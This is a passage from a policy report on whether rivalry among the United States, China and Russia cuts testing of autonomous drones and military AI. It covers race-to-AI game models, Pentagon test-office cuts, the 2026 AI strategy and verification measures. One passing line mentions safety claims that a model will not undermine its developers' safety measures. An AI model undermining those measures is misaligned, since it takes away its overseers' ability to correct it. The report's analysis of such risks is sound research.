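By contrast, an older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), modeled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI and found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

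A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a disaster that is more likely by *ε* if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

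*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Some values from these formulas show how much the results depend on the conditions.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are known |
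|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it is of little use as a policy because an army has some idea of what its own drones can do. The last two columns are the relevant comparison for opacity.

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. When capabilities are public, a team takes large risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. The ratio of the risk with public capabilities to the risk with private ones grows as capability matters more. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, the risk is about 1 percent if each team knows only its own capability and about 10 percent if both capabilities are public.

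The third row is an exception to the unqualified claim in the paper's abstract that information increases the risk. When enmity and the importance of skill are both fairly low, making capabilities public reduces the danger from 56 to 42 percent. Adding teams also usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and capabilities are private, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

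The result is a poor argument for secrecy about testing, because the information in the model is about capability. Each team chooses its level of safety without seeing its rival's choice. The model therefore doesn't cover a government that publishes how many trials its drones must pass but keeps their range and accuracy secret.

### Races between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalized this model for two states competing over a dangerous military technology. Their main change, in an article for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is to let luck affect who wins. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always won. Here a state with a performance lead of *d* wins with probability

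1/(1 + e^(−*md*))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning. If *m* is 10, the same lead gives 88 percent. As *m* becomes very large, the leader is certain to win.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety slightly then greatly improves the chance of winning. In the paper's main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

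Openness reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart in the race, but it gives states that discover they are close more reason to cut corners. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part in the outcome, because cutting corners then achieves little even in a close race.

Drones are hard to place. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one, as most new drones do, and this would count against openness. But they also say that states developing a next-generation fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because they lose little by coming second. The same should be true of most peacetime drone upgrades. If so, whether states are open or secretive about their capabilities doesn't matter much, since they have little reason to take risks either way.

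Two extensions are less reassuring. In the first, both the winner's and the loser's trials can cause a disaster, so each state has less reason to be careful because its own caution removes only part of the danger. The second assumes that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. Under that assumption, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. This result is a useful warning about how an American government might react to China, but it isn't evidence that China is careless, because the model assumes the carelessness.

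The historical examples are also weaker than the mathematics. One is the American buildup during the missile gap scare, which the article attributes to Soviet secrecy. But building a thousand missiles is different from testing each one less, and the article distinguishes races for more weapons from races for new technology.

### The frustrated laggard

Trager also worked on a related model that follows a race over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, varies how much each state knows about the technology, how sharply safety trades off against performance, and how much enmity there is.

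In this model, each state starts at one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by one level each round. It can wait, use the most capable system it knows how to build, or use a weaker system that is safer because the state understands it better. A state at the top level can no longer cause a disaster. Losing the race is always less bad than a disaster. Higher enmity never makes the race safer.

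*Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. The lagging state will gamble if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of working, because it may not get a better opportunity. It won't gamble if it is hopelessly behind. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk, so it becomes more careful.

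In the draft's model, making a technology safer can also make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states always use their most capable version if its chance of disaster is below about 17 percent, and both hold back if it is above about 20 percent. Reducing the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall danger. The percentages depend on the model's settings, but the mechanism is plausible for drones. A commander who would never let a drone choose its own targets at a 20 percent error rate might allow it at 5 percent, and the total number of mistaken attacks could rise.

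This model can't show whether opacity is harmful, because both states always know each other's level. When Stafford and colleagues discuss openness, they mostly have in mind a world where states can steal each other's technology. They think openness could make a desperate laggard more careful by helping it catch up, or make a hopeless one capable and dangerous. Neither possibility has much to do with publishing test procedures.

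### Restraint over time

Rivals that meet repeatedly can also respond to each other's behavior if they can see it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can speed up or pause at any moment. Whenever the leading company is ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Both companies race if the risk is low, the leader pauses to let safety catch up if it is high, and either pattern can last if it is in between. But restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its progress for a while before deploying it, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The authors think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

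Suppose the two states play the game once a year, an accident means a loss of 50, and each state values next year's result at 80 percent of this year's. Both test as long as neither has caught the other fielding early, and after that both field early forever. A state that cheats by fielding early gains 5 a year until its rival finds out and loses 5 a year from then on. If *L* is the number of years before discovery, cheating brings no net gain as long as 0.8^*L* is at least one half, which is true for three years but not for four. Both states can therefore keep testing even if observation is slow and imperfect, but not if cheating is never discovered.

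The models disagree about opacity because some describe a single race, in which learning that a rival is close gives a state a reason to cut corners, while others describe a long relationship, in which seeing what a rival does lets a state reward restraint. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, contains a similar disagreement about the race to general AI. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals, while Miles Brundage argues that the main danger is the competition itself, because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners.

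It also matters whether rivals can see that a promise is being kept. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies may keep racing even when they expect the prize to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. Their university, UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a company that convincingly commits to caution can get its competitors to slow down too. A government that announced longer drone trials would need some way to show that it was holding them.

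### Is an unsafe weapon a weak weapon?

Most of these models assume that a state gives up performance when it chooses safety. But an army gains little from a drone that crashes or can't find a tank in fog. Scharre argues that rigorous testing is a military strength in the long run, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that loosening safety standards in the name of an arms race harms national security.

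The two-state game partly supports this. Suppose an accident reduces a state's payoff by 50, but an untested drone delivers only 40 percent of the expected advantage, or 4 instead of 10. A state that fields it alone gets 4 − 5 = −1, compared with 0 if it tests. If its rival has already fielded early, testing gives −4 and fielding early too gives −5. Testing is now better in both cases, although the accident and the rivalry are unchanged.

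However, a drone's unreliability restrains an army only if the army knows about it, and it finds out by testing. If officers believe that the drone will deliver 90 percent of the advantage, they expect 9 − 5 = 4 and field it, though the true figure is −1. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, but that their decisions to adopt AI depend on how confident they are in it. An overconfident army may skip the tests that would have corrected its estimate.

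"Unsafe" also covers some faults that matter much less to the user than others. A drone that misses tanks is a weak weapon, but a brigade that counts only the tanks it hits may be satisfied with a drone that also hits civilian buses. The argument that unsafe weapons are ineffective is therefore a good reason for armies to test whether a drone works and whether it will attack their own side, but a much weaker reason to test whether it will spare civilians.

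Some safety measures do reduce performance. For example, raising the confidence score that a drone needs before it attacks reduces attacks on civilians but increases missed targets. Better software can reduce both errors, but whoever sets the score still has to trade one against the other. Testing, by contrast, mainly takes time and money, and it often makes the weapon better.

### Who bears the cost of an accident

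The disaster in the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models harms everyone, including the state that causes it. Few drone accidents do such widespread harm. If a loitering munition attacks its own brigade, for example, the state that launched it suffers most of the harm. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold when accidents hurt only the state that used the technology. The one important difference is that a state no longer has a reason to take risks to win before its rival causes a shared disaster.

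Accidents that hurt foreign civilians are more of a problem. Suppose an accident in the two-state game does 150 of damage, but 100 of it falls on people the government ignores. The government counts only 50, so it fields early, though it would have tested if it had counted all the damage. Making accidents more destructive doesn't encourage testing if the government ignores the extra victims.

Accidental escalation is closer to the shared disaster in the models. If a Chinese drone mistakenly sank an American ship near Taiwan, both countries could end up in a war that neither wanted. Both governments therefore have a reason to be especially careful with weapons that operate near each other's forces, even if they are careless elsewhere. A single measure of a country's attitude to safety would not reflect this difference.

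### Governments with many deciders

Abraham and colleagues assume that each country acts as a single decision-maker. In practice, the officer who schedules a drone's trials may care more about meeting a deadline than about the balance of power.

Suppose a program manager gains 2 from a promotion for delivering on time and would lose 5 if there were an accident. If skipping the remaining trials carries a 10 percent risk of an accident, the manager's expected loss is only 0.5, so the manager skips them. The country may lose far more than 5 from an accident, but the manager doesn't bear that loss. The manager would make the same choice in a country with no enemies, because the calculation doesn't include a rival.

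An independent tester has the opposite incentives, because the tester would be blamed for a fatal accident but get little credit for early delivery. The tester may therefore keep testing a useful drone for longer than the country would want. How much a state tests depends partly on which of these people can overrule the other, and a game with one player per country leaves this out.

This makes the claim about rivalry harder to prove. If a Chinese factory skipped its winter trials, the two-state game could explain it, but so could a manager chasing a bonus. Both causes may also be present, if ministers who fear the United States set tighter deadlines that the manager has to meet to earn the bonus. To separate the two, a researcher would have to find out who set the deadline and why.

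### Many small fieldings

The models by Armstrong and by Trager and his colleagues also end when somebody wins. That may suit a race to build the first atomic bomb or the first superintelligent AI, but it fits drones less well, because armies field them in thousands of small batches, change the software, and field them again. A better seeker might give one side an advantage for a few months, until the other side copies it or learns to jam or deceive it.

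Countries should have less reason to take a large risk for a short-lived advantage, because it is worth less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable, and its title suggests that self-interest could even lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Repeated fielding also lets armies learn from one another. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that companies sometimes deploy AI too early in an effort to get ahead, but sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to themselves. The PLA can similarly wait and learn from the failures of Russian drones in Ukraine.

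Small risks add up, though. If each new version of a drone's software has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident, an army that fields 50 versions has about a 39 percent chance of at least one such accident. This can happen even when each decision looks sensible to the officer who makes it, and no single version may seem important enough to justify a full set of trials.

War also raises the penalty for falling behind in each small contest. A Russian or Ukrainian brigade that is a month behind in resisting jamming can lose soldiers every day, even if no drone will decide the war. In the two-state game, a larger penalty for falling behind can make rushing the better choice even when accidents do serious harm. A model of peacetime competition between China and the United States may therefore predict Russia's behavior at the front poorly, and that behavior may reveal little about how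 China tests its weapons in peacetime.

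## Whether competition has reduced testing in practice

In formal models, rivalry leads states to test less under some conditions but not others. Checking whether this has happened in practice requires comparing testing over time, and of the three countries, only the United States publishes enough to attempt that. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the office that oversees its operational testing, and in January 2026 it adopted an AI strategy that describes testing rules as an obstacle to speed. It is fairly clear what the Pentagon did, but much less clear why, or whether the military has run fewer trials as a result.

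### Cuts at the operational test office

In a May 27, 2025 memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying weapons quickly, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He did not mention China or AI.

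The most detailed count of the losses comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorized civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | Change, May 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 | −59% |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 | −57% |
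| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 | −47% |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 | −36% |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 | −74% |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 | −10% |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 | −49% |

By January 2026, the office had about half the civilian posts it started with, up from a third in June 2025. Other counts differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff before the cuts, 82 of them civilians. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter from critical lawmakers that quotes GAO as saying civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, but omits that some had since been restored.

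The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. That is about three programs per civilian post before the staff cuts, nearly six in June 2025 and nearly four in January 2026. GAO says the office shortened its list for several reasons, so the loss of staff may not explain the whole drop.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They thought weapons were now more likely to have undocumented shortcomings when they reached troops. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The staff had just lost half their colleagues, which gave them some reason to stress the harm, but GAO also concluded that the office's capacity had shrunk.

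GAO's findings concern the overseers' capacity. They don't show that the armed forces, which conduct the trials themselves, ran fewer of them. Still, a program manager in a hurry can more easily drop the winter trials if no independent overseer has time to read the test plan.

The risk is probably greatest on the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets programs skip some of the usual purchasing steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests, but GAO did not report that this had happened.

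By July 31, 2026, the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the lawmakers' demand for an explanation. The removal makes it harder for the public to judge American testing and to use it as a baseline for China and Russia. It hides little from China, which has had years to copy the old reports.

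### The Pentagon's case for speed

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 is much more explicit about competition. In it, Hegseth calls military AI a race, concludes that "speed wins", and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean that a system does what people intend, and which officials also use to mean agreement between offices. On either reading, he accepts more mistakes in order to move faster.

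The strategy lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and security approvals. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. It also tells officials to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Three days later, Hegseth said in a speech that barriers in testing and other areas would now count as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

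Hegseth's strategy still calls for testing. Of its seven priority projects, one, Swarm Forge, is meant to discover and test new ways of fighting with AI, and another, Ender's Foundry, to improve simulation. Hegseth wants soldiers to try new software in the field and report back "within days not years", so that developers can update it faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, fielding a system and correcting it quickly is a way of testing it.

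Supporters can also argue that delay gets people killed, though the strategy doesn't include this argument. In 2007, while roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq, the Pentagon bought and shipped mine-resistant trucks before it had finished testing them. Some rolled over too easily, but the trucks protected their crews from bombs much better than the Humvees they replaced. More soldiers would have died if the Pentagon had waited for another year of trials.

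Some of the barriers probably do little good. Before the military can run new software on its networks, officials have to grant it an "authority to operate", which is mainly a cybersecurity approval. According to Courtney, the Air Force routinely takes three to six months to do this, so it can't meet a 30-day deadline. *Outpaced*, a CSET policy brief (Carroll 2026), notes that people describe the process as slow and duplicative. Checking the same software twice for the same flaw delays its use and adds little safety.

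But a security approval is very different from a trial of whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor. The strategy lists both under "blockers", so an official who wants to drop the trial can make the same argument as one who wants to drop duplicate paperwork.

### What has changed since January

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has waived any testing. GovCIO's *‘Godsend’ Memo Streamlines Innovation at War Department* quotes an official who said the department had been able to change policies "within a day", but the remark doesn't identify the policies.

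The board can't waive the law that requires major weapons programs to go through operational testing before full production. Directive 3000.09 is only department policy, so the board seems able to waive its reviews of autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's draft bill would prevent that by making the reviews law. WashingtonExec (2026) quotes Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, who noticed that the strategy doesn't mention any controls to compensate for a waiver. An obvious control would be to examine the first 100 strikes by a drone that had skipped its final trials.

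Most of the publicly known changes concern software approvals. The Army opened Project Gatekeeper in October 2026 to accredit companies' software faster, and plans to add advanced AI models to its security testing, according to Mitchell's *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (2026). GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that the Pentagon is also trying out AI agents on its compliance paperwork. Faster approval doesn't have to mean less testing. If an AI model can search overnight for security flaws that would take a reviewer weeks to find, the Army could test more software in less time.

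Orders to move faster also don't always work. The strategy called for first demonstrations of its priority projects within six months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon missed this deadline and has not commented on the projects' status. They think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but that the Pentagon hasn't built up its ability to evaluate what it adopts. In May, for example, it increased the number of advanced AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff. The presidential memorandum of June 5 made "assurance", which means ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it provided no budget for this work and named no office to do it.

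GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, describes a Pentagon division meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust, partly through rigorous testing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings on the website Bot Mutiny. Officials blamed the lapse on other priorities. It began under the previous administration, more than a year before the strategy, so the strategy can't have caused it.

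Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense act Congress passed for fiscal 2026. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require standards. One provision, according to Courtney, required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write performance standards and testing procedures for AI models.

### Fielding as a form of testing

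GAO partly agrees with Hegseth about how to test. In December 2025 it recommended that the Pentagon involve testers early, test repeatedly and keep collecting feedback from users, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Early involvement will be harder for a test office with half its former civilian posts.

Using a weapon in the field has two advantages as a test. The enemy tries to defeat it in ways its engineers didn't think of, and it is used many times. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, which would be a huge program on a test range but could take an army at war only a few weeks.

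However, developers learn only about failures that someone notices and reports. Suppose soldiers launch 10,000 self-targeting drones. Five percent crash soon after takeoff, and the crews report 95 percent of those crashes. Another 1 percent each attack a civilian vehicle far behind enemy lines, and the developers hear about only 2 percent of those attacks. They will learn of 475 of the 500 crashes, but only two of the 100 attacks on civilian vehicles.

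They then send out an update that halves the crashes but doubles the attacks on civilian vehicles, from 100 to 200. Reported failures drop from 477 to about 242, so everyone involved thinks the drone has improved. The fast correction has made the drone more dangerous to civilians, and faster updates would only do this sooner.

Even visible failures can take a long time to fix. American soldiers in Vietnam knew immediately when their M16 rifles jammed, and some died because of it, but the problem was still serious enough in 1967 for Congress to open an investigation. The rifle's faults were also among the scandals that led Congress to create the operational test office.

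The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how hard it would be to count wrong targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through the Maven system to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, though the software didn't necessarily propose every target. If 1 percent of those strikes hit the wrong target, there were 130 mistakes, mostly in places where Americans couldn't go to check.

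Frequent updates also make a good record less informative. If a drone gets new software after every 200 flights, 200 flights without a failure show only that the current version's failure rate is probably below 1.5 percent. Results from earlier versions provide some evidence about later ones, but only if the update hasn't changed how the drone recognizes its targets.

The Pentagon could address part of this by investigating a random sample of strikes. If investigators examined 300 of the 13,000 and found no wrong targets, the error rate would probably be below 1 percent. They would need satellite pictures or witnesses, and some cases would stay unresolved. But using the system would then be much closer to testing it, because investigators would find mistakes that nobody had reported. The strategy calls for measures of how AI affects missions, and these could include the number of wrong targets.

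### The case against lower standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies, make the fullest case against lowering standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* starts with the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop ways of deciding how much risk from a technology the public should accept. He wanted engineers to measure the risks and elected governments to set the limits. He did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why competition with China should prevent the same approach today.

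They argue that no government has set such limits for military AI, and that AI companies have substituted looser methods. In traditional engineering, a "safety case" resembles the Pentagon's assurance case and covers one specific use. Companies now apply the term to broad claims about a model's behavior, such as the claim that it won't try to undermine its developers' safety measures. A model can pass general tests of such claims even if no one has checked whether it can find a target in fog.

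For comparison, Khlaaf and West cite a scale of "safety integrity levels". Level 2 allows a system to fail between 0.1 and 1 percent of the times it is needed, and level 4 allows at most 0.01 percent. Showing that a drone meets the 1 percent limit would take about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it meets level 4 would take about 30,000. The Pentagon wouldn't have to require level 4 for every drone, but publishing the failure rate it accepts would at least let people debate whether that rate is appropriate.

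Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This seems too strict for some weapons. If the only alternative is a piloted drone, and pilots hit the wrong vehicle three times as often as the software does, the software may be the better choice. The objection still has some force, because a thousand drones with the same software may all mistake the same kind of bus for a troop carrier, whereas pilots' mistakes vary.

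The paper offers an argument, not measurements. Its main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to study large AI models and which led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and West say that few details of its test methods are public. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show how much testing took place before or after. They also place much of the blame on companies that profit from military sales, so the paper supports a commercial explanation at least as much as one based on rivalry. It anticipated the language of the January 2026 strategy, in which Hegseth refers to "the AI arms race".

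Abou-Elias and Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, go further in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. They write that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, since the Pentagon's strategy also calls for measures of impact. But it sets no minimum for reliability, and officials can count deployments much more easily than mistakes.

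Kane and Chaudhry's objection may appeal more to people who want fast adoption. They argue that soldiers who haven't seen evidence of when a model fails will learn not to trust it and work around it. In that case, skipping the evaluation would slow adoption.

### Experiments and wargames

No published survey experiment or wargame appears to test directly whether news of a rival's progress makes officers, officials or the public more willing to field an untested weapon, though a few come close.

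In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments on the American public. People were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they had read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. This is evidence that rivalry affects public support for developing these weapons, but people who support development can also want the weapons to be fully tested.

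In a wargame study that Max Lamparth and colleagues published in 2024, 214 national security experts handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers varied what they told the teams about the accuracy of an AI weapon. This could show whether players respond to reliability, but not whether rivalry changes that response, because China was the rival in every game.

In another game, *Intelligence Rising*, players ran governments and AI companies. Drawing on 43 sessions over four years, its facilitators reported in 2024 that races tended to be destabilizing. These were their impressions, and the designers had built competition into the game, so it can't show how the same players would have behaved without a race.

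A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether competition makes officers more willing to cut testing short. Researchers would give officers the same file on a drone that selects its own targets and has completed half of its planned trials, then ask whether to field it now or finish testing. Half of the officers, picked at random, would also read that China had just fielded a similar drone. If 30 percent of officers who hadn't read this news and 40 percent of those who had chose to field the drone now, the study would need about 350 officers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

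Adding more groups to the survey could help separate the causes. Some officers could read that American troops were dying for lack of the drone, and others that the trials had gone over budget. The answers would still be hypothetical, and an officer who chooses caution in a survey may act differently under pressure from a general. Even so, the survey would provide much better evidence than anyone has now, without requiring secret data.

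### Three countries under different pressure

Russia has the clearest reason to hurry, but that reason comes more from the war in Ukraine than from any race to lead in AI. Russia began using the V2U drone, which probably selects its own targets, while Ukraine was jamming radio links and satellite navigation. Ukraine has also been testing self-targeting drones in combat. Because the two countries have very different governments and allies, the war is a likely reason that both are using such drones.

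Some of Russia's tolerance for unfinished weapons predates its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia reportedly accepted the Uran-9 ground robot into service in early 2019, three years before the invasion and a few months after one of its own researchers had described serious faults in the robot.

China faces much the same rivalry as the United States, but isn't fighting a war. The PLA's short contract deadlines could mean that it is rushing weapons into service or buying cheap prototypes to test later. China's written rules have moved in the opposite direction from American policy. It issued new regulations on testing in 2022 and revised its rules on equipment research in 2025, when the Pentagon was cutting its test office. This suggests that rivalry doesn't always loosen testing rules. But China's rules may not describe how it tests weapons in practice, and the public summaries leave out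 most of the detail.

Rivalry can also be a reason to test more, since commanders who expect to fight a strong enemy may want harder trials. Congress created the American test office during the Cold War, and the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it despite the Soviet threat.

Rivalry alone can't explain the recent American record either. The office's list grew from 237 programs in 2021 to 265 in 2024, while American officials treated China as their main military rival, and then fell by about a third in one year. The United States had a new administration by then, but China hadn't suddenly become a much greater threat. Rivalry may still have influenced that administration.

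### Telling the causes apart

The strategy's talk of a race is good evidence that Pentagon leaders use rivalry to justify speed. It is weaker evidence that rivalry caused the changes, because leaders who already wanted to cut bureaucracy could use the same argument. The strategy doesn't name China or Russia, though its classified annex may.

A desire to shrink the government explains the 2025 cuts at least as well as competition does. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) took part in the review that led to them. DOGE also cut civilian agencies unrelated to weapons. Saving money is a less convincing motive on its own, since $300 million was less than 0.04 percent of a defense budget of roughly $850 billion.

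The cuts may have had a more specific motive. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reports that, according to sources, the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, partly triggered the cuts. If the sources are right, the aim was to protect a favored project from scrutiny. Rivalry would still be part of the background, since the shield is meant to stop missiles from countries such as China and Russia, but it wouldn't be the direct reason for the cuts.

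The cuts also don't fit a simple explanation based on competition with China. The test office lost 74 percent of its posts in land warfare, 47 percent in naval warfare and 36 percent in space and strategic warfare. A war over Taiwan would mostly involve ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, so officials trying to speed up weapons for that war would have had the most reason to cut naval and space testers. They may have kept more of those testers because those weapons mattered most, which would mean that rivalry protected some testing.

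Commercial pressure is easiest to see in the 30-day rule, which requires the Pentagon to adopt each new American model within a month of its release. The requirement would apply even if Chinese progress stopped. Hegseth writes that commercial innovation is fueling the race, and companies that hope to sell to the Pentagon have a strong incentive to encourage that view.

War is now a possible cause of reduced testing in the United States as well. The Iran campaign can't explain the January strategy, which came first, but it may explain haste since then. To separate the effects of war from those of competition, researchers could compare software that American forces used against Iran with similar software that they didn't. If testing time fell only for the first group, war would be the more likely cause.

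The best evidence on whether rivalry has reduced testing would be dated test plans for many weapons. Researchers could check whether the Pentagon shortened trials more for weapons after Chinese counterparts unexpectedly appeared than it did for other weapons. They would have to check that budgets and managers hadn't changed at the same time. The Pentagon has the necessary records, and GAO could probably do the study without publishing the classified parts.

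Russia may eventually allow a simpler comparison, between its testing during the war in Ukraine and its testing afterwards. If it gives new drones longer trials once the fighting stops, the war was probably the main reason its earlier trials were short. If the trials stay short, analysts will have to look harder at its rivalry with NATO, its budget and the habits of its arms industry.

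## What states could show each other about their testing

Governments hold test records that outsiders lack, so they could answer some of these questions for one another. Believable evidence of testing would help both sides in the version of the two-state game where falling behind hurts most. But it is hard for a state to provide that evidence without helping its rival defeat the weapon.

Diplomats call such voluntary steps confidence-building measures. They reduce a rival's uncertainty without a binding treaty, and range from publishing a rulebook to letting foreign inspectors open up a drone.

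### Two meanings of verification

Engineers and diplomats mean different things by "verification". Engineers check that a drone meets its specification, while diplomats want to check that another government is keeping a promise, such as a promise that a person approves every attack. A drone that finds and destroys tanks on its own would break that promise even if it worked exactly as specified.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It urged the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways of showing other countries that a weapon is "working as intended" without revealing sensitive details. That would help prove a weapon is reliable, but it wouldn't verify most promises, since a drone designed to choose its own targets is working as intended when it does so.

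Promises about nuclear missiles are easier to check than promises about autonomous weapons because inspectors can count warheads. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. Adding warheads takes crews and heavy equipment, but switching a drone from remote control to autonomous attack may take one changed setting, which a technician can change back before the next inspection.

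Test results are also more sensitive than a count of warheads. If China showed that one of its drones misses half of all tanks in fog, an enemy would know to move its tanks in foggy weather.

### Publishing rules and comparing definitions

The easiest step is to publish test policy. China could release all 56 articles of its 2022 testing regulations instead of a summary, and outsiders might learn who can waive a trial and whether retrained software needs a new one. The PLA would give up very little, because publishing a rule that requires trials in fog wouldn't reveal how a drone performed in them. But a government can publish strict rules and ignore them, or keep the exceptions in a secret annex. The United States recently became less open when its operational test office took its annual reports offline.

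Exchanging testing procedures and definitions would let each side ask the other questions. Russia's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes ordnance, China's proposed ban covers almost no weapons that an army would want, and the American directive treats any weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous. Officials could start by classifying the same ten well-known weapons, including the Harpy, and comparing their answers. Engineers could then explain how many trials each type needs and who can stop it from being fielded.

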